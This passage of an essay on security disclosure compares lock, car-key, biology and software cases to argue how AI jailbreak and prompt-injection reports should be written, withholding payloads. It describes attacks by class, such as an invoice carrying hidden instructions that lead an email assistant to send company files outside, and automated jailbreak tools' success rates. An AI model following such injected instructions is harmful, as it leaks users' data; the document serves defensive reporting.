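
Disclosure that speeds up a patch may also lead to earlier and more widespread attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that became public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Their summary for LSE Business Review gives the data as 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and spread to more of the possible targets, but they also ended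 sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. The effect was larger when many flaws became public at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy security staff.

Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended sooner because defenders put countermeasures in place sooner. They therefore don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their data can't show whether it is, because an alert records an attempted attack whether or not it succeeded. If the same number of attempts arrive before most firms have protected themselves, more will probably succeed. Ransbotham and Mitra also point out that most of the harm may fall on the weakest and poorest, who are least able to react in the first few days.

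Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied flaws that attackers exploited before the public knew of them. They took known flaws in Windows software and identified the malicious files that Symantec, an antivirus company, had linked to each. Then they searched records of files downloaded to 11 million computers to find when each file first appeared. If a file appeared before its flaw became public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret.

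They found 18 such flaws, including 11 that nobody had known were being exploited before disclosure. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and during that time 15 of the flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of new malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day, an increase of up to five orders of magnitude.

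This rise can't be attributed to published exploit code alone, because disclosure can bring an announcement, technical details, working code and a patch within a few days, and attackers can learn from all of them. The sample also includes only flaws that someone had already found worth attacking, so an ordinary flaw might attract far less interest. Some of the rise may come from attackers repackaging one exploit as thousands of different files, although Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains all of it. They also acknowledge that computers with Symantec's software may differ from others.

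Before disclosure, most of the flaws affected a small number of victims for a long time. After disclosure, attacks became far more common, at least as measured by the number of malicious files. A researcher who keeps a flaw secret may therefore protect most users while leaving the few people being targeted exposed, without ever learning who they are.

### How often exploit code appears, and what follows

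Most software flaws never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and found public exploits for 3,164, or about 4%. When an exploit did appear, the median delay was two days, although a minority of late exploits raised the mean to 91 days.

The 4% figure counts only public exploits, which people write for flaws that interest them. It leaves out exploits that attackers write privately, so it isn't an attacker's chance of getting a working exploit. An average over thousands of flaws is also a poor guide to any particular one, because the risk is very uneven. Allodi (2018) reports that a handful of vulnerabilities carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most, and that attackers may use the same exploit for two or three years before widely replacing it.

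The most direct evidence on how the timing of exploit code's publication matters comes from Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v6*. Kenna Security, which sells vulnerability management, commissioned the study and supplied the data. According to Duo, more than 17,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2019, and the study focused on the 473 that attackers had exploited.

Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction v7* used repair times from several hundred organisations to compare how fast companies repaired software flaws with how fast attacks spread among companies. Repairs reached the halfway point in one month, while attacks took two and a half months to become as widespread. Defenders were ahead most of the time when the patch came before exploit code, but when the code came first, exploitation began 47 days earlier and attackers were ahead for nearly the whole period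 studied.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that releasing an exploit before a patch did not make companies more urgent about fixing the problem. This is compatible with the findings of Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast vendors wrote patches, because Kenna's data concern the vendors' customers. Publicity can push a vendor to write a patch sooner, but customers can't install the patch until it exists.

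The 47 days still don't measure the effect of a researcher publishing code. Duo notes that the study counted attackers' own code as exploit code, along with researchers' proofs of concept and tests written for defenders. In some cases the attack probably came first and made the code known, so no researcher could have prevented the attack by withholding code.

A fairer comparison would use flaws of the same kind that differ only in when the code came out. Flaws that vendors fail to patch by Project Zero's deadline come fairly close, because the team publishes details whether or not a patch is ready. It reports no substantial difference in how often opportunistic attackers reuse a flaw when the details come out before the patch rather than after. But it gives no counts, only a few dozen flaws missed the deadline, and most of its exploits need a lot more work before attackers can use them. The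 finding is good evidence that publishing incomplete code does little harm, but weak evidence about payloads that are ready to paste.

### Public attack tools

Metasploit, the toolkit Miessler cited in his reply to Cox, makes working exploits permanently available. A user can choose one, point it at a computer and run it. A security tester can use it to prove to a client that a server is missing last year's patch, and a criminal can use it to break into the same server.

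By 2001, Schneier had seen opinion shift on several such tools. Critics had vilified Dan Farmer for writing SATAN, an early program for finding weaknesses in networks, but security companies were soon selling similar scanners. Criminals could use L0phtCrack to break weak passwords, and its makers marketed a later version to administrators for testing their users' passwords. Schneier thought marketing was sometimes the only difference between a good tool and a bad one. When in doubt, he preferred to give people what they needed, even if criminals got it too.

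Happe and Cito cite a survey in which practitioners agreed that such tools have both benefits and harms. They also quote an argument that restrictions hurt defenders more than criminals, who can buy equivalents on black markets that law-abiding people can't use. But they knew of no academic research on the ethics of open-source security testing tools. Both sides in the debate have relied largely on professional opinion, which can't show whether Metasploit has prevented more break-ins than it has caused.

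Security testers release some kinds of tool more freely than others. They commonly release programs that automate one technique, such as sqlmap for SQL injection, but often release an exploit for a specific flaw only after coordinated disclosure. A third kind of tool controls computers that a tester has already broken into, and ransomware gangs could use it in the same way. The makers of Cobalt Strike, a commercial product of this kind, often check buyers' backgrounds. But anyone can download open-source alternatives such as Mythic and Havoc, so these checks do little to stop a criminal who is willing to use one of those instead.

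AI testers now have similar tools. An issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, *Shai-Hulud's Source Code Leaked, Break Into Buildings for $*, describes a system from the company Dreadnode that takes a goal in plain English and chooses from more than 45 attack strategies. In three hours it ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model and succeeded in 85% of them. However, asking directly for the harmful content worked 80% of the time, so the test provides little evidence of what the tool would add against a better-defended model.

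If a tool like this works well against a current product, attackers and defenders testing their own systems both have less need of a printed payload. The Metasploit comparison is weaker for a library of fixed payloads. A tester who gets an old exploit to work on a company's server can usually tell the company which patch to install, but if an old jailbreak works on the company's chatbot, there may be no patch, and the company learns only that it has a problem.

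### Rebuilding an exploit from its patch

Withholding an exploit is useful only until attackers can write their own, and a patch helps them do that. They compare the patched and unpatched versions of the program to find the code that changed, work out what mistake the change corrects, and write an input that triggers the mistake on unpatched computers. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues showed that a program could do some of this work automatically.

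Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw. Its researchers have seen attackers quickly work out the full details of a flaw even when the vendor and the finder withhold them. Most defenders lack the resources for that much analysis. The team therefore thinks that secrecy after a patch keeps more information from defenders than from attackers. This is a strong argument for publishing soon after a software fix.

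AI models have made it much easier to work out a flaw from its fix. PentesterLab's founder, Louis Nyffenegger, writes that an attacker can now find the relevant change in minutes and have a model explain it in seconds. Maintainers used to slow attackers down by mixing a security fix with unrelated changes, but a model can quickly read through all of them. In a recent WordPress case known as wp2shell, other people reconstructed the flaw and developed working exploits before its discoverers had published their research. Nyffenegger gives no dates for the first exploits in that case or in Fastjson, so his examples show that withholding details failed to prevent exploits, but not how long it delayed them. He still thinks, as he had argued before, that AI helps defenders more than attackers.

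The Copy Fail flaw shows how quickly people reuse published exploit code. It affected major versions of Linux released since 2017 and let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. The security company Theori published a write-up and a proof of concept. Within a day, another company, ReversingLabs, had seen more than a dozen variants in circulation, according to tl;dr sec. Most were the same program with its text rearranged, which was enough to change the hash.

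A variant in circulation isn't necessarily an attack, since researchers also rewrite and test exploits. ReversingLabs also used the code to write detection rules. It based the rules on a piece of text that the exploit couldn't work without, so they caught the rearranged copies. An injection written in ordinary language may have no such piece.

Some maintainers of open-source software now doubt that embargoes are worthwhile. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told a security mailing list that he was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with an AI model. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that the ease of rediscovery depended on how much the flaw cost to find. He contrasted a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer with one that Anthropic has spent tens of thousands of dollars to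 find. He also warned that dropping embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often, because AI had made it easier to report flaws than to fix them.

The argument continued in May, in an exchange reproduced in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (ROI AI, 2026). Jacob Bachmeyer pointed out that working in secret takes effort and can delay the patch, and that if an attacker finds the same flaw with the same tool, the delay helps only the attacker. ROI AI, posting from a sales address, called it careless to make reports public and said it had used LLMs to collect vulnerabilities that "reckless engineers" had described in public. Bachmeyer suspected he was arguing with a machine built to promote a product.

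Before such tools existed, rediscovery seems to have been uncommon. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that outsiders had found about 5.7% of a stockpile of secret flaws after a year. Project Zero, by contrast, says attackers find the same flaws as its researchers often enough to affect its policy. The rate probably depends on where each side looks, and people who use the same model to search the same code are more likely to find the same flaws.

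Dahlman's test of cost applies to jailbreaks too, and FAR.AI's tests showed how widely that cost varies between models.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A vendor that runs its model on its own servers can fix it without releasing the patch. If it retrains a classifier, for example, attackers can't compare the old version with the new one and see only that some requests no longer work. Withholding the payload should therefore protect a hosted AI product for longer after a fix than it would protect open-source software. An assistant whose code is public lacks this advantage. If its developers add a rule that stops it from sending mail while it reads an attachment, an attacker who reads the change will know what to try on companies that haven't updated.

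Customers of a hosted model also can't ignore a fix, whereas the owners of the computers hit by the worms Culp described had ignored fixes for months. Open-weight models are closer to the software of 2001, because each organisation decides when to replace its copy.

But Culp's comparison with aspirin is weaker for AI flaws, because their fixes are often partial. An administrator can install a reliable patch without knowing how the attack works, but a company that has to choose its own controls needs that knowledge to choose them.

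Software advisories can usually list the versions a flaw affects, so an administrator can check a server's version and know whether to act. Hosted AI products often have no visible version number, and two companies may have given the same product different permissions. A deployer may therefore have to test the exact text of an attack to find out whether it works, and the result may go out of date whenever the vendor changes the model or a filter.

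A single test is also less informative. Many software exploits work almost every time against a vulnerable version, whereas a payload may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose the invoice text works on 20% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An administrator who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, and needs 14 attempts to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.04. An attacker can send 14 invoices just as easily and needs only one to work. A company therefore needs the report's success rate to decide how many times to test.

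Software products often share a weakness because they share code. Copy Fail affected many versions of Linux for this reason, and one fix to the shared code could serve all of them. Project Zero's early notices also rely on a fix passing from one supplier to everyone who builds on its work. But jailbreaks can transfer between competing vendors' models that share no code, so no single supplier can write a fix for all of them. If a researcher tells only one vendor and waits 90 days to publish, the other vendors are as exposed on publication day as they were at the start.

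## Partial publication in biology, car security and locks

Owners of locks and cars often can't fix a flaw quickly, and nobody can patch a virus or a toxin, so researchers in these fields have had to decide what to publish about dangers that might last for years. In several cases, someone tried to separate the most usable part of a finding from the rest, as a redacted jailbreak report does.

### Locks, from 1853 to 2003

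In 1851 Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith visiting London for the Great Exhibition, picked a lock that the firm Bramah had long displayed in its window with a public challenge. George Price writes in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that Bramah fitted the lock with its latest improvements and renewed the challenge. He adds that educated people began to study a subject that only the trade had understood.

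Two years later Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, rejected the fear that discussing lock-picking teaches people to steal. They wrote that thieves "already know much more than we can teach them", but honest buyers needed to learn which locks were weak. The book compares this with newspaper reports on how London milk sellers adulterated their milk, which taught customers to be careful without teaching the sellers anything new.

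This argument works only if thieves already have the knowledge and buyers can act on it. Hobbs and Dodd simply assert that thieves have it, and Hobbs sold locks himself, so he gained when buyers lost faith in his competitors. Buyers could act on it, since Bramah had an improved lock to sell them. But the argument doesn't require a writer to publish every step, just as a customer can be warned that a seller may have watered the milk without being told how to hide the water.

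Some locksmiths later favored secrecy instead. In 1953 Clyde Lentz and Bill Kenton advised readers of their manual on opening safes to destroy the book once they had mastered it. In *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, Blaze compares their advice with the 1853 passage and wonders whether secrecy protected locksmiths more than their clients.

Many offices and apartment buildings use master-keyed locks, in which each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. In *Cryptology and Physical Security*, Matt Blaze (2002), then a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, showed that someone with the key to one door could work out the master key for the whole building. The materials cost less than about two dollars, and the attack worked on every system he tested.

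Blaze first circulated the details privately among lock specialists, police and security researchers. After a few months he saw evidence that the details had reached the underground, and in January 2003 he decided to warn the public by releasing the full paper and a fact sheet for people who run buildings. *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), the fact sheet, lists what an attacker needs, including access to one lock and its key, and identifies which locks are not at risk. Blaze advises owners to give up master keying where they can, buy designs that resist the attack, or split a building into separate systems so that a copied key opens fewer doors. He also acknowledges that no simple fix is completely effective.

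A building manager could follow the fact sheet's advice without learning how to make a master key. The fact sheet links to the paper, so readers could still find the method, but it shows how much of a warning can be given without explaining the method. FacilitiesNet's *Key Control Gains New Urgency* repeated the warning for building managers, mostly in the fact sheet's terms.

Locksmiths were furious. Blaze (2003) writes in *Keep it secret, stupid!* that most of the letters he received said both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. He thought these objections cancelled each other out. They are more compatible than he suggests, because "everyone" probably meant every locksmith, and a method known throughout the trade can still be new to most of the people who might misuse it. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, said in *Master Key Copying Revealed*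 that anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keying knew such techniques.

Blaze's attack on master-keyed locks could be learned quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Master Keys Vulnerable* quotes a witness who saw him guide a graduate student through it in five or six minutes. The locksmith trade was also inconsistent about secrecy. Locksmith Ledger's *The Case Against Master Keying* (2003) called the prospect of newspaper coverage disturbing, but explained the method itself and then advised locksmiths to stock up on high-security locks.

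The locksmiths had a better objection, which Blaze recalled in a later online thread. They argued that repairs would be so expensive that everyone was better off if the flaw stayed secret. Blaze's paper supports the point about expense. After an attack, the owner has to rekey every lock and hand out new keys, and the old locks remain exposed until the work is finished. But the trade had kept the flaw secret for decades without using that time to make repairs. Resistant designs already existed, and Blaze says they failed in the market because customers didn't know why they should pay for them.

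*Locks and Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2003) argues that many customers would have done without master keys if they had known the risk. It also cites a thief who made a master key for a set of safe-deposit boxes in 1994 and stole $1.5 million in jewels. That theft proves that at least one criminal knew how to make a master key before Blaze published, but not that most burglars did. Neither Blaze nor his critics counted burglaries before and after 2003, so the effect of Blaze's paper on crime is unknown.

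Blaze could not have withheld only a small dangerous part of his paper, because the method was short and followed from the weakness. He wrote that the method becomes rather obvious to anyone who applies the basic ideas of code-breaking to a lock. In the Amazon report on Fable 5, the request to repair faulty code had the same property. In such cases, the choice is between a fact sheet and full publication.

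The dispute returned in 2006, when Marc Weber Tobias and others showed the American public how to open locks by "bumping" them. The locksmiths' association was again furious, Tobias recalls in *Locks and the Concept of Responsible Disclosure v. Irresponsible Non-Disclosure* (2008). By then some manufacturers were changing their approach. Tobias writes that the lock maker Medeco had enlisted hobbyist lock-pickers and said it did so mainly because they were committed to responsible disclosure. He doubted that its motives were purely altruistic.

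### The Megamos Crypto car key

An immobiliser prevents a car's engine from starting unless the car detects the right chip in the key. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege studied one such chip, Megamos Crypto, used in many Audi, Fiat, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo models. They worked out its secret algorithm from software supplied with a device for programming car keys, and found three ways to recover the code stored in a key. They began the work after local police told them that thieves were stealing some cars in a way nobody could explain.

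In *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (2015), Verdult, Garcia and Ege say they notified the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. According to Bitdefender, they told Volkswagen directly in May 2013, only three months before they were due to present the paper. Volkswagen asked for a version without the codes. ITPro's *VW gets High Court to ban scientists from revealing luxury car security* reports that the researchers declined, arguing that the public had a right to know about weaknesses in systems it relied on.

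On 25 June 2013, Mr Justice Birss of the High Court in London granted Volkswagen an interim injunction, a temporary order pending trial. In his judgment, which the IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) discusses, he recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. The order covered key sections of the paper, and the researchers withdrew the whole paper from the conference. The University of Birmingham, where Garcia worked, said it was disappointed but would defer publication (Satter, 2013).

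Verdult still gave a talk that August. In its published summary, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2013) promised background on immobilisers and a survey of alternatives that used openly designed encryption, but not the technical core. That information could help a carmaker choose its next chip, but it was of little use to a driver who already owned one of the cars.

Verdult and colleagues also protected their claim to the discovery by publishing a hash of the finished paper. The hash revealed nothing about the attacks, but once the paper was released, anyone could calculate its hash and confirm that the text had not changed since 2013. A jailbreak researcher can do the same with a withheld payload. Because a payload may be short enough to guess, and a reader could confirm a guess by hashing it, the researcher should add a long random string before calculating the hash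 and keep that string private too. The hash would prove that the researcher had the text when the hash was published, but not that the text worked.

After negotiations with Volkswagen, the paper appeared in August 2015, complete except for one sentence. Verdult, quoted by Bitdefender, said it contained "an explicit description of a component". The published version included all three attacks. One took about 30 minutes against several real cars. Another recovered poorly chosen codes in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop, once the attacker had prepared a large table.

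Satter reported in July 2013 that the paper described three ways around a chip in millions of Volkswagens, so Fortune (2015) was only partly right to complain that the public could have known about these risks two years earlier. The injunction apparently delayed practical advice for drivers along with the details of the attacks. On some keys, anyone with a compatible reader could change a setting to block one of the attacks, but this step is not in the summary of the 2013 talk. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, also recommended measures that knowledgeable users could take themselves.

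The delay gave manufacturers time. Verdult and colleagues understood that measures were in place against two of the attacks, both of which depended on poor configuration. But the remaining attack exploited the cipher's design, and only a redesigned chip could stop it, so cars with the old chip stayed vulnerable after publication.

The Conversation's *Why there must be freedom to publish flaws and security vulnerabilities* argues that the injunction was pointless because the information was already online. Bitdefender says the software containing the algorithm had been available since 2009. But anyone who found that software still had to extract the algorithm, understand it and discover its weaknesses, all of which the paper did for its readers. The argument is stronger against the 2015 deletion. A specialist could probably recover the missing component from the same software, using the rest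 of the paper as a guide, so the deletion mainly hindered people who could follow the paper but not repeat the extraction.

An academic closely involved in the case told the Dutch magazine Computable that he could live with the change to the text. He regretted the time and money lost, and said the experience did not encourage researchers to report flaws only to the manufacturer.

### Bird flu, botulinum toxin and protein design

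The best-known attempt to redact biology papers failed before anyone printed a redacted version. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed roughly half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*, each on a laboratory version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets.

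In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked both journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not compel them to do so. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said the journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written plan for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

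The US government did not produce a workable system for sharing the details in time. Flu researchers in many countries wanted them, and officials had to consider export controls and freedom-of-information law as well as each applicant's reasons. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his revised paper abroad, and granted it in April.

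The board reconsidered on 29 and 30 March, after both teams had revised their papers. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It said the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that knowledge of specific mutations might improve international surveillance. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the details stayed out of print for about six months after the board's request.

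The public already knew the most alarming conclusion, that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, and the dispute made it famous. That knowledge gave governments a reason to prepare for a pandemic, but it was much less useful to a laboratory checking whether a virus from a poultry farm had begun to change in the same way. The laboratory needed to know which changes to look for. The board had asked the journals to remove information that both attackers and defenders could use.

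In October 2013 Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon, of California's public health department, reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, from an infant with botulism. No existing antitoxin seemed to work well against it. After consulting federal agencies, and with the journal's agreement, they withheld the toxin's genetic sequence until an effective antitoxin was available. They still published information about the patient, the laboratory tests and the apparent gap in treatment.

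Other scientists needed the bacterium or its sequence to check these claims. Researchers at a federal agency published the sequence about a year later. In 2015 a team led by scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. So the main reason for secrecy, that the toxin was untreatable, was wrong, and secrecy had probably made the mistake harder for outsiders to find. Withholding the sequence was still reasonable on the evidence available in 2013, since an untreatable toxin would have been much worse than a year's delay.

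A more recent case had an access system from the start. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for protein design could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of this software missed. Before publication, they had worked privately with the software's developers on improvements that caught most, but not all, of the designs they considered most likely to work.

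The paper explains the weakness, the tests and the limits of the repair. The most sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that checks who is asking and why before it releases anything. *Science* agreed to this arrangement, and Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz worked, helped fund it so that it would last. This solved the problem that had prevented the H5N1 papers from being redacted. The arrangement is only about a year old, and its value depends on whether IBBIS can approve legitimate researchers quickly and keep the material from leaking.

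### The conditions for useful redaction

Withholding part of a publication worked best when outsiders could not easily rebuild that part, readers could still learn from the rest, and someone could give the missing part to people who needed it. The table compares the cases on these conditions.

| Case | Could outsiders rebuild the missing part? | What could they learn without it? | Who could grant access? |
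| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Master-key fact sheet, read without the paper | Yes, several people had rediscovered the method | Which buildings were at risk and how to protect them | Not needed, because the paper was public |
| Megamos talk, 2013 | Only with expert work | Which alternatives carmakers could use | The researchers, within limits set by the court |
| Megamos paper, 2015 | Probably, with the same software | Almost everything | No public scheme |
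| H5N1 papers, as the board first proposed them | Experts disagreed | That spread through the air was possible | Nobody had a workable system |
| Botulinum papers | Only with the bacterium | The medical case and the apparent lack of an antitoxin | The California team |
| Protein-design paper | Partly, with expertise and effort | How screening failed and how far the repair worked | IBBIS |

A jailbreak string is usually easier to replace than the botulinum sequence was. A laboratory without the bacterium could not recover the sequence by guessing, but anyone with a chatbot account can try different wordings and see each result within seconds. FAR.AI's tests showed that the effort needed to find a working string varies widely between models, so withholding one does more good for Fable 5 than for Grok 4.5.

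If the rest of the report reveals the string or explains how to produce new ones on demand, the researcher is in Blaze's position and has to either withhold the method too or accept that skilled readers will be able to reproduce the attack.

Strings also go out of date, unlike a toxin's sequence. A string for a hosted model may stop working at the next update, and it is useless against that model once the vendor retires the model. A researcher can withhold the string until then without depriving defenders of current products of much they need. People can keep running an old copy of an open-weight model for years, so withholding the string from the public may make sense for as long as they do.

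How much readers can learn from a report without its payload depends mostly on the system attacked. A redacted report on the email assistant can serve the same purpose as Blaze's fact sheet. But if the finding is an unexplained string that makes a chatbot answer forbidden questions, readers of the redacted version may learn only that the chatbot is vulnerable, which is about as much as the public knew about H5N1 in December 2011. Even if the researcher adds test results, a deployer may have nothing to fix.

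The Megamos injunction is a warning against removing too much from a paper. If a vendor's lawyer asks a researcher to cut a whole technical section, the cut may also remove the description of a setting that would protect customers. The researcher should keep every sentence in the section that a deployer could act on, unless it would substantially help an attacker.

The botulinum case suggests that a researcher who withholds a string should give it to at least one independent tester, who would try to disprove the reason for secrecy. The researcher might be withholding it because it appears to work on every model and get past every filter. If nobody else has the string, nobody else can discover that one vendor's filter already blocks it, or that a simple change to another product would. The researcher should also set a date to reconsider, because an attack that can't be fixed now may be fixable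 later.

The access condition is easy to meet for the first recipient, the vendor, which can confirm its identity in minutes and start testing the same day without a laboratory or a government plan. It is harder to meet for the many small deployers, whom nobody can vet one by one. Companies that screen DNA orders, by contrast, are a fairly small group that an organisation like IBBIS can learn to recognise. Managed access for AI payloads therefore has to begin with only some of those at risk.

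Even within that group, a string is unusually easy to leak, because a recipient can paste it into a message and the next reader can use it immediately. Most readers of a leaked botulinum sequence could not have used it without a laboratory and considerable skill. Each additional recipient of a jailbreak string therefore adds more risk than an additional recipient of the sequence, if both recipients are equally likely to leak and the possible harm is similar.

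## How to write a report around the boundary, the preconditions and the failed controls

If only a few people can safely have the payload, everyone else has to be able to act on the report without it. They need to know which boundary the attack crossed, which preconditions it depended on and which controls should have stopped it. Writers use all three terms loosely, so a test for each can help them check a draft.

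### Testing a draft

The sentence that states the boundary should name a source and an action, and someone with the logs should be able to tell whether the system broke the rule. An example is "The content of a supplier's document may not cause the assistant to send company files outside the company." "The assistant ignored its safety guidelines" is inadequate because it names neither a source nor an action. If the sentence would have to change had the attacker used different words, it describes the payload. For a chatbot, the sentence could be "A user whose identity nobody has checked may not get working malware from the model."

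A precondition is something whose removal stops the attack, and the only way to be sure of one is to remove it and try again. When the invoice attack worked, the assistant could open attachments, the invoice was in English and the employee had asked for a summary in the morning. Probably only the first of these mattered. A few failures after a change prove little, because an attack that works on 20% of attempts will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, even if the change was irrelevant.

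The report should name the specific control that failed and say what it should have done. For example, it could say, "The approval step should have asked the employee before the assistant sent a file to a new address, but it covered only messages that the employee had dictated." An engineer can then see what to change and how to test the change, which "The filter failed" would leave them to guess. If no such control existed, the report should say that it was missing and where it would have acted.

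Outsiders often can't see the controls inside a hosted product. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts while designing a form for reporting AI flaws. Academic researchers doubted that a reporter could tell whether training data or a system prompt had caused a problem in a closed system. But a reporter can always describe what was visible, such as that no approval request appeared, and label any explanation as a guess.

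Separating missing controls from preconditions is useful to a deployer, even though a missing control could also count as a precondition, since adding it would stop the attack. Many preconditions are features that customers want, such as opening attachments, and a company may refuse to remove them, but it has little reason to refuse to fix a control.

This way of writing comes partly from accident investigation. Air accident reports set out the facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations. Investigators often use the psychologist James Reason's model, in which an accident happens when several layers of defence fail together, and they ask what each layer should have done.

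Security catalogues supply the other two elements. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, even an unwritten one. The policy corresponds to the boundary and the conditions to the preconditions. They define both "hazard", the safety engineers' term, and "vulnerability", the security professionals' term, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They also list fields for compatibility with CVE, the main public register of software vulnerabilities. These include two preconditions, namely the privileges an attacker needs and whether a user has to do something first.

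### The lethal trifecta as a list of preconditions

The lethal trifecta describes a family of attacks by their preconditions, which are private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025. A reader doesn't need to see a payload to check whether another product meets these preconditions.

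According to Willison, the vendors promptly fixed almost all of these cases, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This removed one precondition, but the model itself may have remained just as easy to fool. The description also helps people who connect tools from different suppliers. Each tool may be harmless alone, but Willison warns that no vendor can protect a user who combines all three properties.

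A report on a single product has to be more specific. Willison points out that an agent can also leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link. If a researcher tests only email and lists "can send mail" as the precondition, a company may block outgoing mail and think its product is safe. The report should therefore list the routes the researcher tested and those left untested.

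Preconditions also belong to a particular harm. Taking away the assistant's ability to send mail prevents the theft but not a distorted summary.

### What goes in each field

The report should start with the system, its version and the date of the test. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a model's name was not enough. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, an API or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms that Longpre and colleagues studied have a field only for the name or leave the other details to free text.

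For an application, the description also has to cover what surrounds the model, because the same model may resist an attack in a plain chat and fail when it reads retrieved documents. TAIRC's *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an article from an AI evaluation research group, lists the tools, their permissions, the approval steps and the external data sources. If the product shows no version number, the exact time of the test can help the vendor identify what was running. A session identifier lets the vendor find the log, but it is only necessary in the vendor's copy of the report.

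The report should then state plainly what access the attacker needs. The invoice attack requires only an employee's email address, not an account or password. If the report omits this, readers may assume that the attacker had already broken in.

After the boundary and the preconditions, the writer describes the events in order and by class: an outside document contained an instruction, the assistant followed it, and the assistant searched for an unrelated file. The description needs to show how far the attack got, but not the wording of the instruction or the method of hiding it. TAIRC distinguishes a model that repeats hostile text from one that proposes a forbidden action, and an action that another control stopped from one that the system completed. It recommends reporting the "maximum authority crossed", because a single success rate can combine cases where the model only produced strange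 sentences with cases where files were stolen.

The success rate still matters, and it needs a count and a margin of error. Suppose the researcher sends the same invoice 50 times, in a new session each time, and the contract leaves the company on 10 of them. The observed rate is 20%, but 50 trials can't fix the true rate exactly. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

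Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 50, the interval runs from 11% to 33%.

An administrator can use the lower figure to plan a test. If the true rate is 11%, the administrator needs 26 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once, compared with 14 if the rate is 20%. A report that gave only the 20% figure would lead the administrator to stop too early.

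The interval accounts for chance, but not for an attacker who improves the text. TAIRC describes an experiment that the US government's AI testing centre published in January 2025. The strongest existing attack on an agent succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack, which the testers adapted to the model, succeeded 81% of the time. A result of "10 of 50" therefore describes only one text, and a deployer should expect a determined attacker to do better.

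Researchers should report failures with the same care. With no successes in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. If all 50 trials fail, this text probably works less than 6% of the time, but that doesn't show that the product is safe. In a competition that TAIRC also cites, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once.

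When describing harm, the report should separate what the researcher demonstrated from what might follow. A model's account of what it did is poor evidence because the account may be fabricated. In the invoice case, the researcher can instead check that the file received outside the company is identical to the dummy contract. If nobody tried the attack on other folders or products, the researcher should state that in the report too.

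A report can give defenders signs of the attack to look for in their logs. A search for the payload's words would miss a reworded attack, so the assistant's behaviour is usually a better sign. For example, if an assistant opens an outside attachment and then sends a file to an address the company has never written to, that is worth investigating, whatever the attachment contains.

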